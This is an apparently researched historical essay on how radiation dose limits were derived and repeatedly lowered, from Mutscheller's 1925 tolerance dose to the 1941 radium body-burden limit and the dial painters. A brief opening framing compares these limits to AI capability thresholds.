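# How official radiation dose limits were repeatedly lowered, and what the record implies for AI capability thresholds

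## What a radiation dose limit is, and how the limits have fallen

A radiation dose limit is the highest dose of ionising radiation that a worker or a member of the public may receive from regulated sources in a set period, usually a year. Expert bodies have recommended such limits since the 1920s, first for doctors and technicians who worked with X-rays and radium, and later for nuclear workers and the general public. They have lowered most of the limits several times. The international limit for workers fell from roughly 500 millisieverts a year in 1934 to an average of 20 a year now. AI developers and some governments have begun to set a related kind of limit, called capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in an AI model that require stronger safeguards or a halt. Like the bodies that recommend dose limits, they have to set these thresholds before anyone has measured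 the harm well.

Dose limits leave out natural background radiation and the doses that doctors deliberately give to patients, which are both large sources of exposure. The Federal Radiation Council, a body of US cabinet secretaries that issued national guidance from 1960, exempted both, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996). A limit therefore caps what an employer or plant operator may add to a person's exposure, not the total.

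### Radiation outside and inside the body

Unlike radio waves and visible light, ionising radiation carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, which can break chemical bonds in a living cell, including those in its DNA. X-rays and gamma rays are ionising, as are the alpha and beta particles that radioactive atoms emit.

When the source of radiation is outside the body, the dose stops when the operator switches off the X-ray tube or walks away, and a lead screen reduces it. Nobody can switch off radioactive material that a person has swallowed or inhaled. Radium, for instance, lodges in bone, and with a half-life of about 1,600 years, it barely weakens in a human lifetime. Its alpha particles cannot get through the dead outer layer of the skin, but from inside bone they deposit all their energy in the cells next to them. For such materials, early experts limited the body burden,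 the amount of the substance lodged in a person, rather than the dose per day.

Modern rules limit external and internal exposure together. *Occupational dose limits for adults* (1991), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires that a worker's external dose, as a fraction of the annual dose limit, plus the inhaled radioactive material, as a fraction of the annual limit on intake, not exceed one. A worker who has already received an external dose of 3 rem, against a limit of 5, has reached 0.6 of the dose limit and may inhale at most 0.4 of the annual limit on intake.

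### Units and a yardstick

Early radiologists had no agreed unit for X-rays and judged a beam by its effect on skin. An erythema dose was the amount that visibly reddened skin, or about 600 roentgens (R) in the unit adopted later. An international committee adopted the roentgen in 1928, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One roentgen is the quantity of X-rays or gamma rays that frees one electrostatic unit of charge in a cubic centimetre of air. It does not measure the radiation's effect on the body.

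Later units measure the dose to the body. The rad measures the energy that each gram of tissue absorbs. The rem adjusts that figure for biological effect, since an alpha particle does far more damage than an X-ray that delivers the same energy. The sievert (Sv) equals 100 rem, so one rem is 10 millisieverts (mSv). X-rays and gamma rays need no adjustment, and one roentgen is about one rem. Effective dose accounts for exposure of only part of the body by weighting each organ's dose by that organ's share of the total risk. The lungs have a weight of 0.12, so 100 mSv to the lungs alone counts as 12 mSv to the whole body.

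The average person receives about 3.0 mSv a year from natural sources. ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026) describes this estimate, which comes from UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation. The largest part comes from breathing radon, thoron and their decay products, according to the UN's information service, UNIS Vienna. Today's international limit for workers, an average of 20 mSv a year, is nearly seven times the natural dose. The 1934 limit allowed more than 160 times the natural dose.

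### Two kinds of harm

A high dose kills cells. If enough of them die, the tissue fails, and the person develops a burn, a cataract, anaemia or lasting sterility. UNSCEAR explained in a *Report to the General Assembly* that such harm appears only above a threshold. Above it, the harm worsens as the dose increases. Skin reddens at 600 R, and at around 2,000 R it breaks down into a wound like a third-degree burn. Specialists call these injuries deterministic effects.

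Other cells survive with damage, which they usually repair. If the repair is imperfect, the cell can pass the remaining damage to its descendants, which may lead to cancer years later. Damage to an egg or sperm cell may lead to a hereditary disorder. A higher dose makes these outcomes more likely but not more severe. They are called stochastic effects because chance determines who develops them.

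The two also differ in timing. Reddened skin shows within days or weeks. Leukaemia appears about two to 25 years after exposure, and most solid tumours take decades. During this delay, called latency, an exposed group can look entirely healthy. If a doctor examines X-ray workers after five years and finds no injury, that is good evidence about burns but says almost nothing about whether tumours will develop later.

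### Two pictures of dose and response

Each kind of harm has its own model of how the effect depends on dose, and the choice of model determines what a limit can achieve.

A deterministic effect occurs only above a threshold dose. If one person receives 600 R on a patch of skin, the skin reddens. If the same total is spread over ten people at 60 R each, nobody's skin reddens. A limit set safely below the threshold therefore prevents every case.

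For a stochastic effect the usual picture is a straight line through zero, the linear no-threshold model, or LNT. An Oxford group under Angela McLean offered a convenient starting point, which AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford review* reports. If 100 people each briefly received 100 mSv, about one of them would develop a cancer from the radiation over a lifetime, and 42 would develop cancer from other causes. That is an added risk of 1 in 100 per 100 mSv, or 1 in 10,000 per mSv. On a straight line the expected number of extra cancers is then

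extra cancers = number of people × dose to each in mSv × 1/10,000

One extra cancer is also expected among a thousand people who receive 10 mSv each, or among ten thousand who receive 1 mSv each. Here spreading the dose changes who bears the risk but not the expected number of cases, and no limit above zero prevents every case.

The straight line at low doses is an assumption based on what happened to people who received much higher doses. Direct observation cannot easily settle whether the line runs straight down to zero, because a cancer from radiation looks like any other and the expected increase is smaller than the variation due to chance. In a group of 100 people, chance alone moves the 42 ordinary cases up or down by about five, while radiation adds only one.

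Present rules use both pictures. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last rewrote its standards in 1991, it assumed that the risk of cancer and hereditary harm rises in a straight line with dose, and that other harms occur only above a threshold. It therefore set annual limits of 500 mSv to the skin and 150 mSv to the lens of the eye, to prevent burns and cataracts. It set a separate annual limit of 50 mSv to the whole body, to keep the risk of cancer at a level it finds acceptable. Since some risk remains under that limit, the rules also require employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA.

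### Who recommends and who decides

Two private bodies have supplied most of the numbers used as dose limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) began in 1928 at a congress of radiologists in Stockholm and at first covered only medical uses of radiation. According to its own timeline, it took its present name in 1950 to include other uses. Its American counterpart, now the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), started in 1929 as an advisory committee that Lauriston Taylor of the US Bureau of Standards formed at the international body's request. Congress gave it a charter in 1964, but it remains outside government. This report uses the present names for the early years too.

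Neither body's advice is binding until a legislature or regulator writes it into law. This happens often, and many countries review their rules after each set of ICRP recommendations, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment in *International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)* (2013). In the United States, several authorities share this work. The NRC licenses reactors and most man-made radioactive material, a task it inherited in the 1970s from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear energy. Since 1959, federal law has let states take over part of that licensing by agreement, and the states have always had the main responsibility for medical X-ray machines.

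Recommended dose limits can take years to become law. The NRC's 1991 rules adopted, with some exceptions, the ICRP's 1977 recommendations. By then the ICRP had already recommended a lower limit.

### The limits since 1924

The table lists the main whole-body limits for workers. One physicist proposed the first, and the rest came from the two advisory bodies.

| Year | Source of the limit | Limit as stated | Roughly, in mSv a year |
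|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–25 | Arthur Mutscheller | 1/100 of an erythema dose a month | 700 |
| 1934 | ICRP | 0.2 R a day | 500 |
| 1934 or 1936 | NCRP | 0.1 R a day | 300 |
| 1950 | ICRP | 0.3 R a week | 150 |
| 1958 | ICRP and NCRP | 5 rem a year, on average | 50 |
| 1990 | ICRP | 100 mSv over five years, at most 50 in any one | 20 |

Limits for the public were set later than those for workers and are lower. The usual limit from around 1960 was 5 mSv a year, which the ICRP's 1977 recommendations kept. In 1990 the ICRP cut it to 1 mSv, a third of average natural background, and its 2007 recommendations left both that limit and the workers' limit unchanged. Many countries have written the 1 mSv limit into law. British agencies compare their yearly measurements with it, and *RIFE 30, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2024* reports that every dose that year was below it.

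The older figures in the last column are later conversions, since the millisievert did not exist in 1934, and they depend on how many working days a year the writer assumed. With 250 days, 0.2 R a day makes 50 R a year, or about 500 mSv. The JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, gives 600 mSv, which implies 300 days. The customary 300 mSv for the American limit of 0.1 R a day also implies 300 days, so the table understates the gap between the two limits, because the American daily limit was half the other.

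A further difficulty, probably a more important one, is that the pre-war limits referred to radiation in air or at the surface of the body, while effective dose counts what the organs receive. The weak X-rays of the period lost much of their strength before they reached the deeper organs, so a worker at the 1934 limit may well have received an effective dose some way below 500 mSv. If so, the fall since then has been less steep than 500 to 20 mSv, though still large.

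The dates also vary between sources. The Institute of Medicine and the JAEA both date the American limit of 0.1 R a day to 1936, while other histories date the committee's proposal of it to 1934. Some accounts date the ICRP's 5 rem limit to 1957.

The 1958 and 1990 limits both allowed a worker's dose to vary from year to year. The NCRP's 1958 version capped a worker's cumulative dose at 5 rem for each year of age past 18, so a worker of 30 might have received up to 60 rem (600 mSv), with some years well above the average. The 1990 limit allows a worker to receive 50 mSv in each of two years if the next three years add no further dose. The full limit over five years is 100 mSv, the dose in the Oxford illustration. If slow exposure does as much harm as brief exposure, one in a hundred workers who received that dose would develop a cancer as a result.

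The United States never adopted the 1990 cut for workers. Its legal limit is still 5 rem, or 50 mSv, in any year, with no five-year average. States use the same limit. *Dose Limits*, a guide for staff at the University of Illinois Chicago, lists it from the Illinois regulations, along with 1 mSv for the public. Since 1993 the NCRP has advised a stricter lifetime limit of 10 mSv for each year of age. Someone who works from 18 to 65 could receive 650 mSv under that advice and 2,350 mSv under the law. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA from its rules but keep the limit for workers. Kathryn Higley, the NCRP's president, told Fortune (2026) that keeping the limit at 5 rem was one of the proposal's problems.

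## The first X-ray tolerance dose, 1896 to 1937

Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and within months people working with them were reporting burns. According to Lambert, in *Radiation*, Thomas Edison noted injuries to eyes and skin in 1896 and warned against too much exposure. His assistant, Clarence Dally, lost an arm to radiation damage and died in 1904. Most physicians still believed that X-rays were harmless if used sensibly. The rays were very useful, and since nobody could see or feel them, it was hard to believe they could injure anyone.

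Doctors who accepted that the burns were real often blamed something other than the X-rays, such as static electricity from the apparatus or unusual sensitivity in a few people. The American physicist Elihu Thomson experimented on himself in 1896 by holding the little finger of his left hand in the direct beam over several days. The finger was severely damaged, and he warned colleagues against overexposure, "or there may be cause for regret when too late". A test on one finger could not show whether people differ in sensitivity, but it made it harder to argue that only weak or unlucky patients were at risk.

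Working habits changed slowly. Operators judged the penetrating power of a tube's rays by holding a hand between the tube and a fluorescent screen and looking at the bones. In 1903 the German radiologist Heinrich Albers-Schönberg still had to tell colleagues that this was dangerous. A doctor who examined patients with a fluorescent screen in those years received roughly 0.6 to 6 rad a minute on the hands, which would add up to an erythema dose in about two to 17 hours of work.

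### A limit set by a photographic plate

William Rollins, a Boston dentist who had also trained in medicine, was the first to propose a limit. Lambert credits him with more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904, in which he urged physicians to use the smallest exposure they needed, shield the tube and narrow the beam. In his test for shielding, the operator left a photographic plate outside the tube's housing for seven minutes, and if the plate did not fog, the shielding was good enough.

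This first limit, from 1902, was about 10 rad a day in modern units. A worker exposed at that level would have accumulated an erythema dose in two months and some 3,000 rad in a year, around 50 times what the ICRP allowed in 1934. The limit was the smallest amount of radiation that an ordinary photographic plate would readily show, and it had no biological basis. If the plates on sale had been ten times as sensitive, the limit would presumably have been ten times lower.

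Rollins studied biological harm separately. He recognised that X-rays might cause cataracts. His animal experiments pointed to damage to the foetus, and he warned against X-raying pregnant women, but few physicians listened. In 1958 the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked X-rays during pregnancy to leukaemia in children, and the medical authorities at first rejected her work too.

### War injuries and the first rules

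The German Radiological Society published the first protection rules in 1913, and British guidance followed in 1915, but neither stated a dose. According to Meinhold's *The Evolution of Radiation Protection*, the early guidance required a qualified medical practitioner with experience of X-ray work, an enclosed tube, tests of commercial shields, and an end to using the hand to judge the rays.

In 1913 William Coolidge of General Electric introduced a tube with a heated filament in a high vacuum, which was far steadier and more powerful than the earlier gas-filled tubes. Lambert holds that it greatly reduced doses to patients and operators, because some early tubes had needed exposures of more than an hour. But Lauriston Taylor, who ran the American X-ray standards programme from 1927, wrote that the tube's use in the First World War made an already worrying problem much worse, and that hundreds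 of doctors and technicians were severely injured or died (*X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964*, National Bureau of Standards, 1981). Both accounts could be true if the dose for each picture fell while military surgeons took many more pictures, often without precautions.

According to Taylor, the medical profession feared by the end of the First World War that it might have to give up X-rays unless it found better protection. Newspapers took up the issue after the British radiologist Ironside Bruce died in March 1921. A British committee issued detailed recommendations that year, and the American Roentgen Ray Society adopted a very similar set in 1922. Both bodies advised hospitals to put lead around the tube, but nobody had worked out how much radiation the lead should let through. An engineer couldn't calculate that without knowing what dose a person could tolerate every working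 day.

### Mutscheller's derivation

Arthur Mutscheller, an American physicist, offered such a figure at the American Roentgen Ray Society's meeting in September 1924 and published it the next year. Later histories usually give his reasoning as follows:

1. He looked at physicians and technicians who worked in shielded areas, and estimated their exposure from the tube's current and voltage, the filter, their distance from the tube and the time they spent there. It came to about a tenth of an erythema dose a month, or 60 R.
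2. None of them showed any sign of radiation injury, so he judged that level acceptable.
3. He divided it by a safety factor of ten, which gave a tolerance dose of one hundredth of an erythema dose a month, or 6 R.

An account written six years after the paper differs on the first and third steps. In the League of Nations' *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium* (1931), Hermann Wintz, a professor at Erlangen, wrote that Mutscheller based his computations on "several typically good installations" and found that their staff absorbed one hundredth of an erythema dose a month. If that is right, there was no safety factor of ten, and the tolerance dose was the exposure that staff in good departments already received.

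Wintz built his own standard on the paper, so he had reason to read it closely, and his version deserves some weight against the more familiar one. The difference affects whether the early limit can be credited with a margin of safety. The evidence was thin on either account. Wintz says only "several" installations, and neither account gives the number of staff or how long they had worked there. Mutscheller also estimated the doses instead of measuring them, and he had no injured group for comparison.

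Many doctors had been injured in earlier years, and their records could have shown the dose at which harm began, but Wintz thought it impossible to reconstruct their doses. Badly screened tubes had made some parts of a room more dangerous than others, and he believed that developing chemicals, disinfectants and foul air had contributed to the injuries. So the limit was based only on people who seemed well.

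### A poor yardstick

Mutscheller based his limit on reddened skin, although that was not really the injury that threatened a worker behind a shield. A worker exposed at his limit would accumulate an erythema dose, enough to redden skin if given all at once, over 20,000 working hours, or about eight years. Wintz pointed out that skin would not redden at that rate even after 20,000 hours, because it recovers between small doses. When a clinic spread a full erythema dose over five days, the effect was about 35 per cent weaker than from one sitting. Wintz also exposed the same patch of skin on mice to 6 to 60 R a day for a considerable time and saw no reaction.

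Wintz estimated that staff in the less protected departments of the past had absorbed about a hundred times the tolerance dose. Even then, the first injury appeared in the blood, not on the skin. Skin damage came only after years of still higher doses, and it sometimes developed into cancer. Mutscheller had therefore set his limit by comparing a slow exposure, whose main danger was to the blood, with the dose that burned skin in a single session.

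The unit itself was vague. In *A Discussion of the Methods Used for Measuring Roentgen-Ray Applied Intensity*, Portmann quoted one definition as the dose that faintly reddened or bronzed the skin of 80 per cent of patients within ten to 20 days. Another required a pronounced reddening in "a young blonde" within five to seven days. Portmann, who treated patients with X-rays, compared such methods to measuring a mile by a runner's breathing. Results varied with the patient's age and complexion, the part of the body, the quality of the rays and the observer's eye for colour.

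### Did other estimates confirm it?

The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert proposed almost the same limit at about the same time. His figure was a tenth of an erythema dose a year, according to Meinhold, while Mutscheller's monthly limit comes to 0.12 a year. Later writers often mention the agreement, which looks like confirmation.

A wider set of estimates gives a different impression. The League of Nations review collected most of the figures below, and Sievert's comes from Meinhold. All are converted to roentgens per month of 200 working hours, with an erythema dose taken as 600 R.

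| Estimate | Basis | R a month, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Schechtmann, 1930 | Opinion, allowing for ionised air in the room | 1 |
| Fricke and Beasley, and Jacobson, 1927 | Highest exposure in clinics in Cleveland and New York | 2 |
| Sievert, 1925 | A tenth of an erythema dose a year | 5 |
| Mutscheller, 1925 | Staff in good installations | 6 |
| Chantraine and Profitlich, 1928 | Computed value | 10 to 20 |
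| Wintz, 1931 | His own experience | 70 |
| Barclay and Cox, 1928 | One case followed for six years | 100 |

The highest figure is about a hundred times the lowest, though some are proposed limits and others are exposures that somebody had survived without visible harm. A reader in 1931 could still have found support in this literature for a limit well above Mutscheller's or somewhat below it. The entry for Barclay and Cox is based on a single person, who received 0.007 of an erythema dose a day for six years with no apparent ill effects. One American roentgenologist who worked without a lead apron absorbed about 5 R an hour, nearly a month's tolerance dose, and showed no changes in the blood. Neither case is much evidence of what would happen to other people, or to the same people 20 years later.

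The estimates were also not all independent. The German physicists Glocker, Reuss and Behnken assumed the same value as Mutscheller, so their papers add no new observations. Sievert seems to have worked separately, but he used a similar approach and the same unit, and he too treated the absence of visible injury as the sign of a tolerable dose. Mutscheller and Sievert would both have missed any slow-developing cancers, so their agreement was close to worthless as evidence about cancer.

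Wintz saw part of this difficulty. He argued that a harmless dose would have to produce no effect on the cells at all, and that nobody could determine such a dose exactly. Doctors had to settle for calling a dose harmless when the available clinical examinations detected no change. This made the limit depend on how good those examinations were, much as Rollins's had depended on the sensitivity of his plates. This did not trouble Wintz, because he believed that cells could neutralise small amounts of radiation and become used to them. He was right about skin, and he took its recovery from divided doses as evidence for this belief.

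### A limit stated in lead

The Stockholm congress that founded the ICRP in July 1928 also adopted the first international recommendations on protection. The Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray and Radium Protection* (1929) reprinted them for American readers. The recommendations contain no dose limit, although Mutscheller had published his in 1925. One reason was probably the lack of a usable unit. The same congress had only just adopted the roentgen, and Taylor recalled "great confusion and disagreement" over what Mutscheller's dose meant in terms of ionisation.

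The recommendations opened with the assurance that adequate protection and suitable working conditions could avoid the dangers of overexposure. The known effects they listed were injuries to the superficial tissues and "derangements of internal organs and changes in the blood". They did not mention cancer. Staff were to work at most seven hours a day and five days a week, with a month's holiday a year, and to spend their days off outdoors as much as possible. X-ray rooms needed windows, fresh air and preferably light colours. The tube needed a lead enclosure, from 1 mm thick at 75 kilovolts to 5 mm at 225. As a check, a person with well-rested eyes was to stand in the dark at the operator's usual position and look for a glow from a fluorescent screen.

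Wintz then showed how a tolerance dose could replace these rules of thumb. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance and falls exponentially as it passes through lead, so that

dose rate at the worker = tube output × e^(−μd) / a²

where the output is the dose rate 1 cm from the source, a is the distance in centimetres, d is the thickness of the lead in centimetres and μ measures how strongly lead absorbs the rays. For the permitted dose rate he took one hundred-thousandth of a roentgen per second, which is Mutscheller's 6 R a month slightly rounded up. With a current of 5 milliamperes and a worker one metre away, the formula gave thicknesses within 0.2 mm of the 1928 recommendations at every voltage they covered. The match depended on the current and distance he assumed, but it meant that a typical department could adopt the tolerance dose without buying much new lead.

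Exponential attenuation also meant that a much stricter limit required little extra lead. At 100 kilovolts, a further 0.7 mm cuts the dose to a tenth. Wintz considered ten times his chosen limit safe, and admitted that the stricter requirement might be greatly exaggerated. He adopted it anyway because hospitals could meet it, and careful measurements in his own treatment rooms had found no spot that reached it. His argument for the limit therefore relied as much on achievable shielding as on the body's tolerance.

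The recommended thickness of lead was not always enough. Glocker and Reuss measured the radiation that passed through 2 mm of lead only 30 cm from a tube, again at 5 milliamperes. At 100 kilovolts, the radiation was 17 times the tolerance dose, although the lead was thicker than the 1.5 mm listed in the international table for that voltage. They suggested that a somewhat larger dose might be harmless in diagnostic departments, where the apparatus ran for shorter periods, and the German rules allowed about ten times as much there as in deep therapy.

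### From skin to roentgens, 1934

By the early 1930s physicists could express an erythema dose in the new unit. A survey by the German physicist Küstner had found an average of 550 of the older German units for the X-rays then common in deep therapy, or roughly 600 R. The rest was arithmetic, which Meinhold sets out in one line:

600 R / 100 / 30 days = 0.2 R a day

In 1934 the ICRP adopted 0.2 R a day as its tolerance dose. The figure was now expressed in an exact physical unit, but nobody had made new observations of workers to support it. It was still Mutscheller's estimate, multiplied by the average dose for a skin reaction that Portmann had called inconstant and indefinite. The monthly dose was also divided by 30, which counted every calendar day. Divided by the 25 working days that Wintz assumed, it comes to 0.24 R a day.

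The American committee chose 0.1 R instead. One explanation is that Americans customarily measured the beam in air, while a meter on the body gives a higher reading because it also picks up rays scattered back out of the tissue. The two limits would then be almost the same dose. However, backscatter usually adds some tens of per cent to a reading, so rounding would have to account for the rest of the twofold difference. According to Meinhold, who later headed the NCRP, Taylor suggested 0.1 R because of the uncertainty, which would make the American limit deliberately stricter. These explanations are compatible, and a committee that had a reason to go below 0.2 R may not have needed to choose between them.

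The physicist Gioacchino Failla of Memorial Hospital in New York supported 0.1 R a day but pointed out that people who handled radium would need a limit of 5 R a day for their fingers. The committee accepted both figures. Fingers contain almost no blood-forming tissue, so a higher limit for them made some sense. But the factor of 50 came from what the work required, and early radium workers had often burned their hands. One of them, Noah Dorsey, began the Bureau of Standards' radium measurements in 1913 and stopped in 1919 with severe burns to his fingers and hands.

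*X-Ray Protection* (1936), a National Bureau of Standards handbook from the American committee, includes the 0.1 R limit. Two of the committee's eight members represented X-ray manufacturers. For machines above 225 kilovolts, the handbook required the lead jacket to reduce radiation at the operator's position below "the tolerance dose (0.1 r per day)". The committee conceded there that it lacked exact and detailed information on protection at such voltages, and asked anyone with experimental knowledge to send it in.

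The handbook relied on other checks for day-to-day supervision. Once a year, a person with dark-adapted eyes was to look for leaks with a fluorescent screen. At least every four months, each worker was to wear a dental X-ray film, half covered with lead foil, for 15 working days. If the uncovered half darkened appreciably, the department had to find and remove the cause. A worker exposed to exactly 0.1 R a day would have received 1.5 R over the 15 days, perhaps ten times the exposure that had fogged Rollins's plates, so the film probably revealed exposures well below the limit. Workers were also to have regular blood counts and a yearly examination for radiation injury.

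### What became of the radiologists

By 1934, according to Lambert, more than 200 radiologists had been reported to have died of cancers that colleagues attributed to radiation. The ICRP set its first tolerance dose that year, and its confidence in the dose looks strange given those reports. Lambert explains that nobody at the time seemed to realise that cancer would follow after a long delay. That is too strong, since Wintz described X-ray cancers that developed after years of exposure. He treated them as the last stage of visible skin damage from very high doses. If every such cancer began that way, a limit that protected the skin would also prevent the cancer, and the deaths would reflect the past use of unshielded tubes, not a flaw in the new limit.

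The death count could not settle the matter, because it did not include the number of radiologists at risk or the number who would have died of cancer anyway, and nobody knew what doses the dead had received. Most of them had presumably received much of their exposure before 1921, when few departments had proper shielding. Their deaths showed that unprotected work could kill, but they had never worked under a tolerance dose.

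The Oxford group now estimates that a year at the full 1934 limit would eventually cause about five cancers among 100 workers. The true figure was probably lower, since the organs received a smaller dose than the meter showed, but even a fifth of that risk would have added up over a career. Solid tumours take about 25 to 40 years to appear, so the first radiologists to start work under the 1934 limit would have begun to develop them around 1960, after the ICRP had lowered the limit twice.

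## Radium dial painters and the body-burden limit of 1941

In 1941 an American committee set the first limit on radioactive material inside the body. It based the limit mainly on people whom radium had injured, among them women who had painted luminous watch dials, whereas the X-ray limits of the 1930s were based on people who seemed well. The committee allowed 0.1 microgram of radium in the body, and that limit, unlike the X-ray limits, has remained largely unchanged. A microgram of radium has an activity of almost exactly one microcurie (µCi), or 37,000 atoms decaying per second, so the two units are interchangeable for radium.

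### Why swallowed radium seemed safe

By 1920 anyone trained in radium work knew that a strong source could cause burns. Elizabeth Hughes, who joined the radium section of the Bureau of Standards in 1919, learned this from her chief, Noah Dorsey, who had burned his own hands. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) recounts that staff there handled radium tubes with forceps and worked behind lead. They did this to protect themselves from gamma rays, which a sealed tube holding some milligrams of radium emits in large amounts. Dial paint contained about one milligram of radium in 30 to 40 grams of zinc sulphide, so the paint on a brush gave off very little gamma radiation.

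Meanwhile, doctors were prescribing radium as a medicine. Frederick Proescher, who ran the laboratory of a radium producer in Pittsburgh, injected 34 people with radium and wrote in 1913 and 1914 that patients tolerated up to 1,000 µCi well. *Radium in Humans* (Rowland, 1994), a history of the American radium studies by a former director of the largest one, reports that he put the lethal dose at 60,000 µCi. The American Medical Association approved such preparations in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932. Between 1925 and 1930, the public bought some 400,000 bottles of Radithor, a drinking water with about 2 µCi of radium per bottle.

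Several of the promoters took radium themselves and stayed well. Findley John, a Midwestern physician, absorbed an estimated 711 µCi and was still alive at 82. Researchers later traced 29 of his patients. Five had developed bone cancer, and a sixth had developed cancer of the mastoid, the bone behind the ear. A doctor who judged the treatment by his own health, or by how patients felt in the first few years, could easily have missed the cancers.

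Dial painters accidentally swallowed radium when they drew their brushes between their lips to give them a fine point. They used their lips because a cloth or their fingers were too harsh, and some plants taught the technique. Employers assured the women that any radium they swallowed would pass through the gut, and instructors sometimes swallowed paint to persuade them that it was harmless, according to ORAU's *Radium Girls*.

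The assurance held for about four-fifths of the radium. In a later experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), elderly volunteers swallowed mock dial paint, and about 20 per cent of the radium entered their blood. The health physicist Toohey (2010) explains that radium lodges in bone because the body treats it much like calcium, and that the gamma rays laboratories guarded against add almost nothing to the dose there.

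Frederick Flinn, a professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University, estimated how much paint the women swallowed. He collected a week's worth of cloths from a factory where painters used them to point their brushes. From the paint on the cloths, he calculated that a woman who used her lips instead could have swallowed 500 milligrams a day. He did not calculate how much radium this contained. One estimate of the paint's strength from the 1920s implies about 2.5 µCi a day, and another implies 13 to 17 µCi. Even at the lower figure, a painter who absorbed a fifth of the radium would have taken about 125 µCi into her blood in a working year. The smallest intake that researchers have since linked to a bone cancer is 100 µCi.

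### The company, its consultant and Martland

The US Radium Corporation of Orange, New Jersey, employed as many as 250 painters at once. Early in 1924 a dental firm warned the company that some painters seemed to have phosphorus poisoning. That year a dentist, Theodor Blum, described the decaying jaw of one painter as "radium jaw". The company hired Cecil Drinker of Harvard, who investigated with Katherine Drinker and W. B. Castle. He reported in June 1924 that radium looked suspicious and that he could find no other direct cause. The company, citing litigation, had the Harvard group withhold its paper, which was not published until 1925.

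Harrison Martland, the county's chief medical examiner, found more direct evidence in 1925, when he detected gamma rays coming from the bodies of living painters, and radon, the gas that radium decays into, in their breath. He was wrong about part of the mechanism. He believed that the spleen, marrow and liver held much of the radium, and that jaws decayed because specks of paint around the teeth stimulated bacteria. Flinn, whom the company had hired that March, objected that he had found the radium mainly in the hard part of the bone. Chemists confirmed this when they examined the exhumed body of Amelia Maggia, a painter who had died in 1922. It contained about 48 micrograms of radium, 99 per cent of it in the skeleton.

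Flinn was right about where the radium went, but in 1926 he wrongly concluded that dial painting involved no industrial hazard. He did note that five painters from Orange had died of a cause he could not determine. He then examined a painter from Connecticut whose thigh bone had broken when she tripped but did not fall. Her body contained about 100 µCi. After her death in 1927 he changed his mind, and in 1928 he wrote that radioactive material was "at the bottom of the trouble".

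The company did not accept this. In June 1928 its president wrote to New York City's health commissioner that the company had kindly hired people physically unfit for other jobs, and that the public now blamed all of these workers' illnesses on radium. The letter described Flinn's research as the most thorough on the subject and left out Martland's.

In 1929 Martland reported two bone sarcomas among 15 women whose deaths he attributed to radium, too many cases of a rare cancer to be a coincidence. By 1931 he had counted five sarcomas among 18 dead workers from Orange. A federal labour report in 1929 listed 42 people poisoned by radioactive materials, 23 of whom had died. It suggested that the public did not need radium dials and that the government should ban making or importing them. The government did not ban them, and the industry continued with safer methods.

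### Five women and an electroscope

Five former painters, led by Grace Fryer, sued the company in 1927, and the case depended partly on whether their bodies contained radium. Hughes, now working for their lawyer, tested their breath that November. Each woman breathed through drying bottles into an electroscope, in which a charged gold leaf sinks faster when radiation ionises the air around it. The leaf sank at least twice as fast as normal for all five. In court Hughes called the test qualitative. When the company's lawyer pressed her for a quantity, she said "thousandth of a millimicrogram", which he used to argue that the amount was trivial. Her figure was apparently the smallest amount the instrument could detect, not the amount of radium in the women's bodies.

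On 22 April 1928 Flinn examined the women for the company with the chemist Herman Schlundt and the company's vice president, Howard Barker. They measured gamma rays from outside the body and reported no radium. Flinn held the electroscope two to three feet away, with a table screening part of each woman's body. Martland had placed his 18 inches above a patient's chest. Gamma rays weaken with the square of the distance, so the extra distance alone would cut the reading to between about a half and a quarter. Schlundt had tried to calibrate the test by putting 10 micrograms of radium in his vest pockets. At best, the test could show that the women carried less than about a hundred times the 1941 limit.

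Hughes and Alexander Gettler, a chemist, made their own gamma measurements and found at least one of the women radioactive. Soon afterwards Hughes had each of the five women blow on a zinc sulphide screen under a microscope, and every time flashes from alpha particles appeared. The company settled in June without admitting liability. In November Schlundt and Barker repeated the gamma test with Gioacchino Failla, the hospital physicist who later advised on the American X-ray limit. Failla declared all five women radioactive.

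### A method too coarse for the limit

Between June 1929 and March 1930, the US Public Health Service examined hundreds of radium workers and unexposed people with a much more careful version of the gamma test. Each person sat in a fixed position at a special table. Failla calibrated the electroscope by putting radon sources of known strength into a cadaver placed in the same position. The largest body burden was 11.3 micrograms among workers who had started before 1927 and 3.5 micrograms among those who started later, when plants had mostly stopped lip-pointing. Even the lower figure was far from safe by later standards.

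The survey could not have supported a limit of 0.1 microgram. The probable error of a single reading was 0.3 micrograms, so about half of all readings were off by more than that. One person who had never worked with radium had a reading of 0.8 micrograms. The readings could not have distinguished a worker carrying several times the later limit from anyone else.

Robley Evans, a physicist who moved to MIT in 1934, developed better ways to measure radium in the body. Some of the radon that radium produces is exhaled, and the rest decays in the body and produces gamma rays. Evans measured the exhaled part with sensitive radon apparatus and the remainder with a Geiger counter, then added the two. For the gamma measurement, the patient lay bent in an arc around the counter so that every part of the body was about a metre from it. By 1940 there were dependable measurements of 27 people.

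### How the committee reached 0.1 microgram

As war approached, the armed forces wanted luminous dials for aircraft and ships, and a US Navy captain pressed the Bureau of Standards to write safety rules for the people who would make them. The committee of nine included Evans, Martland, Failla and Flinn, as well as representatives of the Navy and the radium industry. It had Evans's 27 cases in front of it:

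| Radium still in the body, µCi | People | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 7 | No symptoms |
| 1.2 to 23 | 20 | All had symptoms |

Harm thus seemed to begin at about 1 microgram, and dividing by a safety factor of ten gave a limit of 0.1 microgram. A 1936 proposal, based on fewer cases and poorer measurements, had suggested a limit of either 1 or 10 micrograms. Most of the injured people in the table carried at least 1 microgram.

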